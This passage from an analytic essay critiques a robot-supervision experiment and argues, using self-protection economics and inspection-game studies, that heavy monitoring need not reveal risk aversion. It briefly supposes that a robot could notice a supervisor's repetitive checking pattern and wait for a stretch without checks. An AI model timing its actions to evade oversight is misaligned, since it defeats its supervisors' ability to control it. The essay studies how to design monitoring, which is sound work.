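Zahedi and colleagues go too far in concluding from the unadvised group that people cannot discover the optimal strategy by themselves. Their test compares the average number of steps watched by the 13 participants with the optimum of 10, and some participants may have found the threshold while others did not. They also had only seven rounds to search for it, and each failed attempt lost them many points. Suppose an unadvised participant watches for 15 steps in the first round and earns 96.55 points. If she tries 12 in the second round and that is enough, she gains about 21 points in each of the six remaining rounds, or 124 in all. If 12 is too few, she finishes that round 179 points worse off than if she had stayed at 15, and may lose more in the next. Trying 12 is worthwhile only if she is at least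 about 60% sure that it will be enough. Otherwise she does better to stay at 15, which would count in the test as a failure to find the optimum.

The benefit of advice is easier to accept but unsurprising. The researchers gave people the correct answer to a problem with a hidden threshold, and participants who tried it could see at once that it worked. No group received a wrong recommendation, such as 15 steps, that would also have kept the robot safe but with more monitoring than necessary. Such a group would have shown whether people check the advice or simply accept it.

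## Does heavy monitoring show that a supervisor is risk-averse?

Zahedi and colleagues used "risk-averse" as a label for the 18 participants who began by watching the robot more than they needed to. Using the term to explain why they watched so much would mean claiming that their utility functions were curved, which is much harder to defend.

### If she knows the threshold

Suppose a participant knows that the robot will take the safe plan as long as she watches for at least 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes. She then knows exactly what she would earn by watching for 20 minutes or for 45, and that she would earn less by watching for 45. Because both sums are certain, she will choose 20 minutes if she prefers more money to less, however risk-averse she is.

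The "risk-taking" label has the same problem. Someone who knows the threshold and watches for only 15 minutes is certain to pay the fine, so she is not taking a risk.

So the people who watched too much must have had some other reason. They may not have known the threshold, or they may have miscalculated it. They may also have thought watching was their job, since the researchers had asked them to monitor the robot for an hour.

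The second experiment suggests that not knowing the threshold mattered a lot, because the participants who heard the answer ended up averaging close to it. A recommendation can change what people believe about a threshold, but it is unlikely to change the shape of their utility functions. (Some of the advised participants may simply have done as they were told.)

### If she has to guess

Now suppose a participant has no idea where the threshold is, and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (no watching) to 1 (watching the whole time). If she watches for a share *x* of the time, the chance that she has watched enough is also *x*. She earns 200(1 − *x*) points by labelling images for the rest of the time. Suppose that if she falls short of the threshold, she gets −200 instead of those points. Her average score is then

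*x* × 200(1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) × 200 = −200(1 − *x*)².

This is zero if she watches the whole time and negative otherwise, so even a *risk-neutral* participant, who cares only about averages, never looks away.

The actual scoring in the second experiment was more lenient, because participants kept their labelling points when they were fined. With the same guess about the threshold, the average score in a single round is 200(1 − *x*) − 200(1 − *x*), which is zero for every *x*.

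| Share of time watching | Average if she loses her labelling points | Possible scores if she keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 0 for certain |
| 0.25 | −112.5 | +150 (25% chance) or −50 (75%) |
| 0.50 | −50 | +100 (50%) or −100 (50%) |
| 0.75 | −12.5 | +50 (75%) or −150 (25%) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 for certain |

Here attitude to risk does determine whether a participant splits her time. A participant who never watches is certain to end with zero, so she faces no more risk than one who watches throughout. A risk-averse participant would be equally happy with either option and would prefer both to splitting her time. Participants who enjoy a gamble would split theirs.

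Under the $80-an-hour rule that the first experiment probably used, a participant with the same guess about the threshold earns an average of 200 − 80*x* − 200(1 − *x*), or 120*x*, dollars. A risk-neutral participant would therefore watch for the whole hour and count as risk-averse by the researchers' definition.

The payoffs in the researchers' game lead to a similar result. If a strict supervisor can only watch the robot carry out its plan and has no idea where the trust boundary is, her average payoff is highest when she watches with a probability of about 0.82. That is two and a half times the benchmark of 0.327, even though she is not risk-averse.

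A participant may have a better idea of the threshold than this. Suppose she is sure that it lies between 0 and 0.5. Under the second experiment's scoring, her average score rises until she watches half the time, at which point she faces no risk. Risk-neutral and risk-averse participants with this belief would both watch exactly half the time, which is still much more than the robot required. But a participant with several rounds left can gain by watching less in an early round to find out where the threshold is.

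### If watching only improves the odds

Outside the laboratory, there may be no level of monitoring that guarantees good behaviour, so that watching more only makes trouble less likely. Economists call this *self-protection*: spending that lowers the probability of a loss but not its size. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the standard model in 1972. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that more risk-averse people do not necessarily spend more on self-protection, although they do spend more on reducing the size of a loss.

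For example, say a supervisor has $100 and may lose $80 of it. She can pay $8 to cut the probability of the loss by ten percentage points. That reduces her average loss by $8, so if she is risk-neutral she doesn't care whether she pays. Now suppose instead that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common way to represent a risk-averse person. The last column below shows the guaranteed sum she would find just as good as each gamble.

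| Chance of loss | Does she pay the $8? | Average wealth | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | $52 | $38.07 |
| 50% | yes | $52 | $33.23 |
| 10% | no | $92 | $85.13 |
| 0% | yes | $92 | $92.00 |

She refuses to pay $8 for the cut from 60% to 50%. If she pays and the loss happens anyway, she is left with $12 instead of $20, and with this utility function, losing $8 matters a great deal when she has so little. She does pay $8 for the cut from 10% to 0, because then the loss can't happen. The most she would pay is about $4.80 for the first cut and $14.90 for the second. She accepts the $8 offer only when the chance of loss starts below about 28%.

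Thresholds like this are common in this subject. Bruno Jullien and colleagues found in 1999 that greater risk aversion raises self-protection only if the less risk-averse person's chance of loss is low enough, as Peter (2024) describes in *The economics of self-protection*. That threshold depends on the utility functions of the people compared, so the result is hard to test.

Peter also gives an example in which risk aversion doesn't affect the choice. Someone with 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. Paying changes neither the average nor the variance of her final wealth. The choice depends instead on *prudence*. A prudent person who has to take on an extra fair gamble would rather face it when she is well off than when she is badly off. Prudent people turn this offer down because it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70.

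Ambiguity aversion, or caution about unknown odds, doesn't consistently predict more self-protection either. Peter cites one analysis in which it increases self-protection and another that gives conditions under which self-protection falls.

The strongest objection to ranking supervisors' caution by how much they monitor is an impossibility theorem that George Sweeney and Randolph Beard published in 1992. For any two people who maximise expected utility, there is always some means of self-protection on which the first would spend more, and another on which the second would. So one supervisor may monitor more than another in one job and less in a different job, even though neither person has changed.

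An observer can't infer risk aversion from heavy monitoring without knowing how likely the supervisor thought trouble was and how much she expected monitoring to help. Risk aversion should make her monitor more if she thinks the robot is fairly reliable and monitoring removes nearly all the danger, but it may make her monitor less if she thinks trouble is likely and monitoring reduces the danger only slightly.

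However, this argument assumes that the supervisor pays for watching out of the same money that the loss would come from. Peter also describes versions of the model in which watching takes effort instead of money. If watching bores a supervisor but doesn't reduce her income, it doesn't leave her any poorer when the loss occurs, so she lacks this reason to hold back. In the robot experiments, supervisors gave up earnings to watch, so the argument applies.

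### What people do in prevention experiments

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Prudence and prevention*, Krieger and Mayrhofer (2017) found that prudent participants chose significantly less prevention than others, as the theory predicts when the cost and the loss fall in the same period.

Masuda and Lee (2018), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, ran a more detailed test with 119 students in Osaka and Seoul. Participants had 1,100 units of money and could lose 800. If they spent *e* units on prevention, the chance of the loss fell to 200/(200 + *e*). A risk-neutral person would spend 200, leaving a 50% chance of loss. Some participants faced the loss on the same day, and others faced it a week later, out of a separate sum. In theory, prudent people should spend less than 200 when the loss is on the same day and more than 200 when it is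 a week later.

Nearly all the participants were prudent, judging by ten choices between lotteries, but they spent too little on prevention, averaging 180.5 units when the loss was immediate and 182.8 when it was a week away. Spending was 10 to 15 units lower for each additional prudent choice. A separate measure of risk aversion had no significant relationship with spending once Masuda and Lee controlled for age, sex and patience, and the estimates were all slightly negative.

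This is evidence against reading caution as risk aversion, but it is weaker than it may seem. Someone who spent 180.5 instead of 200 on the immediate loss gave up only about one unit on average, so participants had little reason to get the amount exactly right. The risk-neutral choice also leaves a 50% chance of loss, and at that probability prudence is, in theory, the deciding factor. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about supervisors of reliable machines, for whom risk aversion is more likely to increase monitoring.

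Masuda and Lee suspect *probability weighting*, a tendency to respond too little to changes in middling probabilities and too much to changes in small ones. They show that it could produce both the low spending and the "prudent" lottery choices, but their experiment couldn't test whether it did. If they are right, the prudence they measured may partly reflect how people misjudge odds.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Mayrhofer and Schmitz (2025), in *Prudence and Prevention*, found that among people over 60 or with a chronic illness, the prudent ones were less likely to get a flu vaccination. They did not find this among younger, healthy people.

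In the experiment closest to supervision, Tan and Basten (2026, *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action*) gave 180 students a fictitious machine that earned 1 unit per stage and became more likely to fail over time. At each stage, participants saw the current chance of failure and could pay 1 unit to end the round safely. A risk-neutral owner should pay once the chance of failure passes a fixed level, which is lower when a breakdown costs more.

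| Loss if the machine fails | Best chance of failure at which to act | Where participants acted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% |

Participants acted too late when the loss was large and too early when it was small. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it should make people act early in both cases, and if anything earlier when the loss is large. The same people would have looked cautious or reckless depending on whether an observer saw only the machines with a small loss or only those with a large one.

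Tan and Basten then fitted several models of choice to the data. The model with only a curved utility function fitted worst, and its estimated curve implied risk-seeking. The best single explanation was anticipated regret, in which people consider how bad they would feel about acting too soon or too late. A combination of regret, loss aversion and probability weighting fitted better still.

Participants' choices also depended on how many decisions they had already made, which should have been irrelevant. In a follow-up, the chance of failure stayed at 10%, low enough that the best policy was never to pay. Participants still paid in 119 of 500 rounds when the loss was 4, and in 157 of 480 when it was 6, typically after waiting several stages. When 39 researchers and practitioners in machine maintenance played the original game unpaid at a workshop, their choices followed much the same pattern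 as the students'.

### Measuring attitude separately

To show that risk aversion causes heavy monitoring, a researcher needs a measure of risk aversion that doesn't come from the monitoring itself. The best-known measure is a list of lottery choices that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one. Someone who switches later gives up money on average to avoid risk.

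The main alternative is a questionnaire that asks people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in areas such as driving and investing, or how often they do risky things.

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, found that people's apparent preference for risk changes considerably with the method used to measure it, and questioned the common practice of relying on a single task. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, average correlations in a comparison of 39 measures were only 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same class, and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different classes.

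That comparison comes from Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. But when they combined the 39 measures statistically, they found evidence of a general tendency to take or avoid risks. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores for this tendency six months apart, much higher than for many of the single tasks. So some people may well be generally cautious, but a single list of lotteries is a poor way to identify them.

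In the largest review so far, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures from more than 579,000 people and reached a similar conclusion. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. Among behavioural tasks, those about insurance had the lowest reliability, at 0.21. That is a problem here because buying insurance is much like paying to prevent a loss. The review also found low agreement between measures.

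Measuring risk aversion unreliably makes its correlation with monitoring look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and a researcher measures monitoring perfectly but risk aversion with a reliability of 0.25. She should expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and would need about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a questionnaire of reliability 0.61, she would need about 140. The robot experiments had 32 and 26 participants, so adding a lottery list to either of them would probably not have shown whether risk aversion and monitoring are related.

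Skill with numbers may also affect how risk-averse someone appears. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, and the results varied a lot from task to task. Someone bad at arithmetic could therefore look cautious in one task and bold in another.

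### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In a better experiment, researchers would first tell some participants the exact threshold and make sure they believed it, perhaps by letting them test it in unpaid rounds. If these participants kept watching beyond the threshold, neither their attitude to risk nor ignorance of the threshold could explain it.

The same participants would then face jobs without a threshold, in which they knew the odds exactly. These jobs would use the numbers from the log-utility example above, except that watching would cost $9 instead of $8, so that risk-neutral people would refuse both offers.

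| Why she watches a lot | She knows the exact threshold | Cut from 60% to 50% for $9 | Cut from 10% to 0 for $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved (logarithmic) utility | stops at the threshold | refuses | accepts |
| She overestimates the threshold or the danger when nobody tells her | stops at the threshold | refuses | refuses |
| Strong sense of duty, or fear of blame | watches beyond it | accepts | accepts |

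Probability weighting would produce the same choices as curved utility, because people who overweight small probabilities will also pay a lot to remove a 10% chance of a loss. Smaller stakes can distinguish the two explanations. If the possible loss is $8 out of the same $100 and removing a 10% chance of it costs 90 cents, someone with logarithmic utility refuses, because removing that risk is worth only 83 cents to her. Someone who treats 10% as if it were nearer 20% still accepts.

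Participants should also say where they think the threshold is before anyone tells them, and earn money for accurate answers. The researcher could then compare how much each person monitored with the best choice given that person's own beliefs. To test whether the remaining differences were related to risk attitude, the researcher could use a numeracy test, a questionnaire and several lottery tasks, with some repeated on another day.

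An experiment on monitoring should also make losses feel real to participants. In *Loss Aversion in the Laboratory* (2014), which uses the Holt and Laury procedure, participants earned money and kept it for a week. A monitoring experiment could do the same, so that participants pay fines from money they already think of as theirs.

The effect of blame has to be tested separately. Zahedi and colleagues counted blame among the supervisor's costs in the robot game, but the only penalty they describe in the experiments is a loss of money or points. A researcher could tell a random half of the participants that, after any loss, they will have to explain to another person how much they watched, and keep the payoffs the same for everyone. If that half watched more, the difference would be the effect of having to explain themselves. A model that treated this effect as curved utility would wrongly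 predict that the same people also avoid risky lotteries.

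## How do inspectors behave in economic experiments?

In the prevention experiments, each participant faced a lottery or a machine. Economists have also had pairs of people play the inspection game, in which one decides whether to inspect and the other whether to comply, and paid both according to the results. These experiments test the odd prediction Tsebelis drew from the game, that how often an inspector inspects depends on the other player's gains and losses and not on her own.

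### An employer and a worker

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) uses a game between an employer and a worker. Each starts with 20 points, and the employer pays a wage of 20. Working costs the worker 15 in effort and brings the employer 60. An inspection costs the employer 8, but she pays no wage if she catches the worker shirking.

| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
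|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | worker 25, employer 52 | worker 20, employer 12 |
| Employer does not inspect | worker 25, employer 60 | worker 40, employer 0 |

If the employer inspects with probability *p*, a worker who shirks earns 40 − 20*p* on average, and one who works earns 25. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.75. If the worker shirks with probability *q*, the employer earns 52 − 40*q* on average by inspecting and 60 − 60*q* by not inspecting. These are equal at *q* = 0.4. So in equilibrium the employer inspects 75% of the time and the worker shirks 40% of the time.

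Now suppose the employer is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of her points, while the worker still cares only about averages. Inspecting is the safer choice for her, because it leaves her with 12 or 52 points instead of 0 or 60. She is indifferent between the two when

(1 − *q*) × √52 + *q* × √12 = (1 − *q*) × √60,

which gives a *q* of about 0.13. Her risk aversion cuts shirking from 40% to 13%, but she still inspects 75% of the time, because that figure comes from the worker's payoffs. If the worker has square-root utility too, she inspects slightly less, about 71.5% of the time.

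An observer would have to look for the employer's caution in how rarely her workers shirk.

### What the employers did

Nosenzo and colleagues ran 15 sessions with 150 subjects, who played 40 rounds and then another 80. In the basic game, employers inspected about 78% of the time and workers shirked 45% of the time, both close to the equilibrium. But the average inspection rate varied from 62% to 92% across sessions.

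The other two versions of the game are more revealing. In one, a worker caught shirking also pays the employer a fine of 20. In the other, the employer pays a bonus of 20 to a worker she inspects and finds working. Either change makes shirking less attractive at any given inspection rate and halves the equilibrium rate to 37.5%.

| | Inspection in equilibrium | Inspection observed | Shirking in equilibrium | Shirking observed |
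|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 75% | 78% | 40% | 45% |
| With fines | 37.5% | 62% | 20% | almost half the basic rate |
| With bonuses | 37.5% | 45% | 70% | slightly above the basic rate |

The two descriptions of shirking come from *Bankers, beware*, a Nottingham School of Economics briefing on the experiment. The briefing also reports that employers and workers together earned almost 19% more with fines than with bonuses.

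The equilibrium rate of inspection is the same with fines as with bonuses, but employers inspected much more often with fines. An employer who inspects may collect 20 points under fines but may have to hand over 20 under bonuses. Employers evidently responded to this difference, although in equilibrium their own payoffs should have affected only the workers' behavior. Economists call this an *own-payoff effect*.

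Workers shirked more than the equilibrium rate of 20%, which made inspecting worthwhile. If they shirked 25% of the time, an employer earned 47 points on average by inspecting and 45 by not inspecting. An employer who cared only about average earnings should have inspected every time, so the 62% inspection rate was, if anything, too low, and is not evidence that these employers were too cautious.

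With bonuses, by contrast, each inspection reduced the employer's earnings by about 9 points on average if workers shirked 48% of the time, yet employers still inspected in 45% of rounds. Risk aversion could explain some of those inspections, because an employer with square-root utility would rather inspect than risk ending with nothing. When the worker departs from equilibrium, the employer's attitude to risk does affect her best choice.

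### Why people respond to their own payoffs

Own-payoff effects also appear outside inspection games. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an experiment in 2001 in which pairs played matching pennies once. One player won 80 cents if the two choices matched and 40 if they didn't, and the other player won the reverse. About half the players chose each side. Goeree and Holt then raised one of the first player's 80-cent prizes to 320 cents. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each side half the time, because the other player's payoffs haven't changed, but 96% of players in that role chose the side with the larger prize.

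*Quantal response equilibrium* allows for this by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always, and that each player's expectations about the other are correct on average. A player who is indifferent between two options chooses each half the time. An inspector therefore inspects more than half the time only if she expects to gain by it, so in this model her own payoffs affect how often she inspects.

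On its own, this doesn't fit the employers' behavior very well. If we again assume that workers shirked 25% of the time with fines and 48% with bonuses, then with fines, inspecting was worth 2 points more than not inspecting, and with bonuses, about 9 points less. If employers were sensitive enough to payoffs for a 2-point advantage to produce 62% inspection, a 9-point disadvantage should have cut inspection to about 10%, but employers with bonuses still inspected 45% of the time.

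Adding *loss aversion*, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, brings the model much closer to what employers did. Suppose an employer sees anything below the amount she can guarantee herself by always inspecting as a loss, and counts losses double. With fines she can guarantee herself 32 points, so ending with nothing counts as losing 64. This raises the advantage of inspecting from 2 points to 10 with fines, and shrinks the disadvantage from about 9 points to 3 with bonuses. If each point of advantage raises the odds of inspecting by 5%, employers should inspect 62% of the time with fines and 46% with bonuses, almost exactly what they did. For the basic game, the same calculation gives only 58%, well short of the 78% observed, so loss aversion doesn't fully explain how employers behave.

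*Impulse balance equilibrium* is based on regret. After each round, a player looks at what the other option would have paid. If it would have paid more, she feels an impulse towards it. The impulse is proportional to the amount she missed, with losses again counting double. In equilibrium, each player's impulses in the two directions balance.

In the basic game, an employer who inspects a working worker has wasted 8 points. One who fails to inspect a shirker ends with 0 instead of 12, which counts as 24. The worker misses 15 points by working unwatched, and a shirker who gets caught loses 5, which counts as 10. The employer's impulses balance when

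8 × *p* × (1 − *q*) = 24 × (1 − *p*) × *q*,

and the worker's when

15 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) = 10 × *p* × *q*.

Together these predict 68% inspection and 41% shirking. The same method predicts 61% inspection with fines (62% observed) and 40% with bonuses (45% observed). It also predicts that bonuses barely change shirking, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts a jump to 70%.

Nosenzo and colleagues found that impulse balance and quantal response with loss aversion both fitted their data better than Nash equilibrium. Choosing between these two models is hard. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared impulse balance with several other models on 12 games. When Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree reanalysed those data in 2011, Nash equilibrium fitted worst and the rest did about equally well. Using other experiments, they also found that the rival models fitted better than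 impulse balance once those models, like impulse balance, included loss aversion.

In the impulse model, the employer inspects more if she alone is loss-averse. She inspects 68% of the time in the basic game if neither player counts losses double, and 75% of the time if only she does. If the worker does too, the rate returns to 68%, because a loss-averse worker needs less watching. An observer who saw only the 68% rate could not tell whether both players were loss-averse or neither was.

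Risk aversion might have the same effect as loss aversion here, since both make ending with nothing look worse. Goeree, Holt and Thomas Palfrey added risk aversion to quantal response in 2003 and found that the combination explained behaviour in a range of matching-pennies games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion were similar from game to game, and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices. This is better support for risk aversion than anything in the robot study. But the estimates describe groups of players, so they don't show that the people who played most cautiously were the most risk-averse. We would need evidence of that to label an individual supervisor risk-averse.

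### When inspecting is the gamble

Inspecting is the safer choice for the employer but the riskier one in the sociologist Heiko Rauhut's experiments, which makes those experiments a useful check.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, analysed the choices of 196 people over 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could each spend 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 if that person had stolen. Inspecting therefore meant a net gain or loss of 5 points, while not inspecting guaranteed no change. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest.

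| Punishment | Inspection in equilibrium | Inspection observed | Theft in equilibrium | Theft observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 83% | 48–64% | 50% | 54–72% |
| 25 points | 20% | 31–56% | 50% | 33–52% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds in each of two experiments, one that began with the low punishment and one that began with the high punishment.

An inspector gains on average by inspecting whenever more than half of the potential thieves steal. With the low punishment, more than half usually stole, so inspectors would have earned the most on average by always inspecting, but they inspected only a little more than half the time. Risk aversion could explain that. With the high punishment, fewer than half mostly stole, so inspecting lost money on average, but inspectors still inspected in roughly a third to a half of cases. Risk aversion can't explain that,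 because they could have avoided this losing gamble at no cost.

Rauhut and Junker explain both results with noise. They simulated players who respond to what they have seen others do, but whose decisions are partly random. The simulation fit the data best when the random component had about half the weight. This fit may be weaker evidence about human reasoning than it seems, because randomness in their model pulls every rate towards 50%, and all the observed rates were between 31% and 72%. Any model with a strong pull towards 50% would probably have fit well.

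Raising the punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern and adds that people learn only slowly in this game.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) then changed the inspectors' payoffs instead of the thieves', in an experiment with 200 people. Stronger incentives to inspect led to less theft, as predicted. They also led to more inspection, although in equilibrium they should not change the inspection rate. So inspectors anticipate the other side's behavior to some extent, but they also respond to their own rewards.

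### How much inspectors differ

Rauhut and Junker found that some people inspected far more often than others under the same rules. They estimated this variation with a statistical model in which each inspector has a personal tendency to inspect. If a typical inspector checked half the time, their estimate implies that someone one standard deviation above the average would check about 76% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below would check about 24%.

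Some of that spread could come from experience, because inspectors who happened to meet more thieves had more reason to check. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents*, largely avoided this problem. Sixty students each played one of two simple games 200 times. After 23 rounds against each other, they unknowingly switched to playing a computer that chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

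In the last 100 rounds, 41 of the 60 people chose their options at rates that differed significantly from equilibrium. The equilibrium for one role in the first game was to choose "left" two-thirds of the time. Most people in that role chose it about half the time, but a few chose the same side almost every time.

On average, these departures did not lower anyone's payoff, because the computer's equilibrium play made both options equally good. Shachat and Swarthout suggest that auditors, too, are likely to miss the best monitoring rate, and so suffer more losses or spend too much on monitoring. But a wrong rate does harm only if the people being audited notice and take advantage of it, and the computer in this experiment never exploited its opponents' departures.

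Their second game comes closer to measuring risk attitude. Each player could take 1 point for certain or gamble on getting 2 or nothing, and the computer made the gamble fair. Of the 30 players, 16 gambled significantly less than half the time, while a few people in one of the two roles gambled in well over half of the rounds. However, the players believed they were playing against a person, so those who avoided the gamble may have expected to lose it.

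Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, reanalyzed the same data to see how people's strategies changed over time. Their model assumes that a player follows one strategy for a while and then may switch to another. For the first game, it implies that in the long run people spend more than half their time choosing each side with equal odds, less than 17% playing the equilibrium, and over 30% repeating the same side. Switches were rare, and people who stopped repeating one side tended to start repeating the other.

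For a supervisor, that last habit could be worse than checking at the wrong average rate, because a robot that noticed the pattern would wait for a stretch without checks.

### Monitors who choose a level

In the inspection game, the inspector chooses each round whether to inspect. In a few experiments, as in the robot study, the inspector instead chooses how much to monitor.

The most recent experiment, in Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach's *Opening the Black Box* (2026), had 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the monitor, chose the probability of detection from five levels between 25% and 85%, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. The potential taker knew the punishment but not the probability of detection. Either the monitor, the third member or a random draw set the punishment, depending on the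 version of the experiment.

Participants also rated their own willingness to take risks. Among the monitors, this rating had practically no relationship with how much they chose to monitor. Those who placed more value on other people's earnings, which was measured separately, tended to monitor more.

That is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that heavy monitors are risk-averse, because the monitor's own money was never at risk. She paid for the level of monitoring she chose and lost nothing more if the taker got away with taking the money, so even a very risk-averse person had no selfish reason to monitor above the minimum. The takers did face a gamble, and among them the same self-rating strongly predicted who took the money, so the questionnaire seems to work when people have something of their own to lose. The monitors' results do show that someone can monitor a lot purely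 out of concern for whoever would suffer the loss.

Takers' beliefs matter when monitoring is meant to deter. When a person had deliberately chosen the punishment, monitors tended to choose higher detection levels alongside harsher punishments, but takers didn't pick up on this. Their average guess about the chance of detection was much the same for every punishment, and only 28% to 42% of them, depending on the version, guessed the actual level, compared with the 20% expected from pure guessing.

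A longer relationship gives the worker a chance to learn. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports another employer-worker experiment, in which the same pairs played repeatedly. An inspection now cost 15 points instead of 8, and in the equilibrium of a single round, employers would inspect 75% of the time and workers would shirk 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time, but workers shirked only 46% of the time.

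At that rate of shirking, an employer earned about 6 points less in the current round by inspecting than by not inspecting. She may have inspected to deter later shirking, since a worker who has seen frequent inspections has reason to expect more. Impulse balance, which is based only on the round just played, predicts behavior poorly here, giving 50% inspection and 60% shirking.

Employers could do better still when they had other ways to influence the worker. Shirking fell to 29% when they could punish the worker after an inspection, at some cost to themselves, and to the same level when they could give a costly reward instead. It fell to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting first. So the amount of monitoring people choose also depends on whether they can use rewards or punishments.

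Human workers may resent close supervision, too. In an experiment David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval reported in 2008, principals chose how closely to monitor agents doing a real task. Closer monitoring generally made agents work harder, but beyond a certain level it could reduce their effort. A personal link between principal and agent contributed to this reduction, as did the agent's concern about how they would share the gains from the work.

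Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found something similar in 2006, although their principals didn't monitor at all. A principal could either require the agent to give a small minimum, at no cost to the principal, or leave the agent free to choose any amount. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, and many principals chose not to impose it. A manager who monitors her staff lightly may therefore do so because she understands how they respond to control, rather than because she is willing to take risks.

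### From employers to robot supervisors

The delivery robot has no feelings, so its supervisor doesn't need to limit monitoring to protect its motivation. She also commits to a monitoring rate before the robot chooses a plan, which the employers and inspectors in these games could not do. The own-payoff effect may still apply to her, because it comes from how people weigh their own gains and losses.

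In the robot game, checking a plan unnecessarily lowers a strict supervisor's payoff by 0.95 units, while failing to check a risky plan lowers it by about 18 units relative to checking. If two people played this game and chose at the same time, impulse balance would predict checks on about 79% of plans, compared with 42.6% in equilibrium. The 79% prediction is the same whether both players count losses double or neither does. People with ordinary attitudes would look "risk-averse" in this game simply because one mistake reduces the payoff much more than the other.

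With a robot that always makes its best choice, a supervisor would regret each check that found a safe plan and so check a little less. Nothing would push her to check more until she dropped below the boundary. That fits the 15 participants in the first robot experiment who sometimes cut their monitoring too far.

Errors in these games also had little effect on payoffs. In the basic employer game, with workers shirking 45% of the time, choosing the worse option reduced an employer's payoff by about 1 point in 34. A supervisor loses far more by falling just short of the robot's boundary, and so has much more reason to be careful than the people in these experiments did.

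The own-payoff effect would be easy to test on the delivery task. Doubling the supervisor's fine for a missed violation does not move the trust boundary, but it would probably make people watch more. Doubling the robot's penalty for failing to reach its goal cuts the watching the robot needs from 33% to 13%, but people who look mainly at their own payoffs would probably watch about as much as before.

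## Does monitoring follow a stable attitude, or trust and experience?

Calling one supervisor risk-averse and another risk-taking suggests a lasting difference between them. If it does last, each should watch a robot about as much in the tenth hour as in the first. If monitoring depends on trust instead, it should fall as the robot proves reliable and rise when the robot fails.

Monitoring can follow both a stable attitude and trust and experience. Two supervisors may both monitor a robot less as they get to know it, while one of them always monitors more than the other. To separate attitude from experience, a researcher has to follow the same people over time and compare people whose robots behaved alike. Most studies do only one of these, or neither.

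### When it makes sense to watch less

In Sheridan's 1970 procedure, the supervisor looks again once another look is worth its cost. A simpler calculation shows what should happen as she learns. Suppose a machine develops faults at random, and each fault costs $50 an hour until she finds it. Each check costs her $1. If she checks every *T* hours, a fault lasts *T*/2 hours on average before she finds it. With *f* faults per hour, her average hourly cost is

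1/*T* + 50 × *f* × *T*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = 1/√(25*f*). If she expects one fault in 100 hours, she should check every two hours. If experience convinces her that there is only one in 400 hours, she should check every four. She now checks half as often, although she cares only about averages in both cases and her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

Researchers had often inferred *complacency*, which means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants, from the faults people missed. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that even an ideal supervisor misses some faults, because she can't look at everything all the time. Someone who checks every two hours will miss three-quarters of the faults that last 30 minutes. To show that she is complacent, a researcher has to show that she checked less often than the best strategy required. Similarly, a fault that occurs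 while a supervisor is looking away doesn't show that she is "risk-taking".

Some people check too little, and how much they check depends heavily on the situation. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they missed few. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

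More recent work treats checking as a choice people make by weighing the effort against the benefit. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in 2023 with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. How readily people accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the system's explanation was to check, and how much money was at stake.

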